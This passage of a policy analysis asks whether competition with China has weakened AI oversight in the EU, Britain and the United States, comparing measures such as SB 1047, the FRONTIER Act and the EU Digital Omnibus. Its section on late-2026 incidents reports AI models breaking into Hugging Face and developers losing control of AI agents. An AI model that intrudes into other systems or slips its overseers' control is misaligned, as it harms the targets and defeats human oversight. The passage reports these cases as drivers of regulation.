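European officials have cited competitiveness more openly. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral, but the binding rules survived. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Its formal reason was that governments were unlikely to agree, but its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the Financial Times that the wider move to cut AI rules was meant to make Europe more competitive.

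The largest delay came through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. It moved the start of duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The duties include risk management, data quality and human supervision. The Commission said that its whole package of digital changes could save businesses and governments €5 billion by 2029. Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

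The EU postponed its high-risk duties but not the duties closest to training oversight, which apply to developers of general-purpose models. Many European manufacturers, banks and employers face the high-risk duties, whereas most frontier developers are American. A government worried about its own companies' competitiveness would relax the rules in this way.

Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but has not passed a law. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government now wants international safeguards first. In both Europe and Britain, officials worried at least as much about losing business to the United States as to China.

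### The measures compared

There are few published estimates of what these measures cost. The best is Astral Codex Ten's rough figure of $25 million for the testing in the main American bills. The cost column therefore mainly describes what a developer would have to pay for.

| Measure | Status | What it requires | Does it touch training? | Likely cost | Was China cited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
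| Biden order | Binding until January 2025 | Reports on large training runs and tests | Reporting only | Staff time | Against it |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, liability | Yes | Staff, testing, legal risk | US competitiveness cited against it |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Binding | Published frameworks, incident reports, audits in Illinois | Very little | Staff, audit fees | Against the first two |
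| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside auditor, board review | Yes, through monitoring | Staff, audit fees | Not in its reported terms |
| Federal release reviews | Voluntary on paper | Limited release until cleared | No | 12 days' delay for GPT-5.6 | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Frameworks, audits, emergency orders | Indirectly | Staff, audit fees | "Adversaries" cited for it |
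| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release | Unclear | Testing, delay | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Embedded evaluators, safety standards, possible growth limits | Yes | Possibly months of lead | Not in its sponsors' release |
| EU Digital Omnibus | Binding | Later start for high-risk duties | No | Lower costs for now | General competitiveness cited for it |
| British AI bill | Promised, not passed | Duties on the most powerful models | Undecided | Unknown | Appeal to AI companies reportedly cited against it |

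### Competition and other causes

Rivalry with China can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then signed SB 53. Chinese models were much closer to American ones in September 2025 than a year earlier, so a governor mainly worried about China should have been less willing to sign. The most obvious difference between the bills is that SB 53 required less. Lighter rules also win support from people who distrust heavier ones. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

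The effects of lobbying and foreign competition are hard to separate, because lobbyists cite competition with China. In November 2025 a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. It claimed that laws like his would help China win the AI race. A company that objects to a rule only because of foreign rivals should stop objecting once the rule binds them equally. If it keeps objecting, its real concern is probably its own costs or freedom.

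Companies that ask for regulation also try to shape it. In October 2026, a federal bill Anthropic had been circulating leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases even harder to stop. Industry critics had also objected to the audits and data-sharing duties in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

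Public opinion probably helped the bills, but the midterm elections can't explain the whole change. A poll for the news site Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. But Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, and the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord both came before the vote.

### Why oversight tightened in late 2026

Incidents best explain the timing. According to LawAI, Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the June draft, said the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had led her to support it. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and legislators introduced the FRONTIER Act that week. China's Moonshot also released Kimi K3 in July. Congress therefore had new reasons to worry about both American and Chinese models, and the bill's sponsors went ahead.

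In a September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as reasons for binding standards. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also wrote about developers losing control of AI agents, and about Congress's earlier failure to regulate social media. AI company employees gave their own warning in a July letter. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a bill to make CAISI track AI systems that develop their successors was a direct response to that letter.

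The incidents also weakened the link between rivalry with China and support for deregulation, because a politician who fears China can still want controls on American models that break into other companies' systems. Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the FRONTIER Act, as saying of innovation and guardrails that "both are necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries".

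Cost also mattered. Nearly everything governments have adopted requires only documents, audits or a short wait. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that rivalry prevents oversight, but not against the narrower claim that it prevents expensive oversight. Rivalry may also have influenced the form of federal oversight, which so far consists of voluntary promises and unpublished reviews.

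### What the bills' passage or failure would show

Passing the FRONTIER Act would add little evidence about whether governments will impose burdensome oversight, because three states already require much of what it contains. If Congress passed MONITOR, that would show it accepts delays before release, though developers already face some delays in practice.

SAFE would test whether rivalry with China prevents oversight that slows American developers. If Congress passed it with the power to limit growth, and CAISI then set a limit that slowed an American developer while China accepted none, rivalry would clearly not have prevented such oversight. Passage alone would be weaker evidence, since CAISI could leave the power unused.

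Failure would be harder to interpret. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so bills introduced in December will almost certainly die and need reintroducing, whatever legislators think of them. Even if Democrats control the next Congress, overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. SAFE has one Republican sponsor so far, Celeste Maloy of Utah. A dispute over state powers or liability could also defeat the bill.

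Amendments would be more informative than the final vote. If legislators kept the audits and incident reports but removed the growth limits, citing China, that would be good evidence that rivalry limits how burdensome oversight can be. If they first removed the liability rules, after lobbying by developers, domestic interests would be the more likely cause. They might also keep the growth limits but suspend them until China adopted similar ones, which would mean they accepted the burden of oversight but not the risk of bearing it alone.
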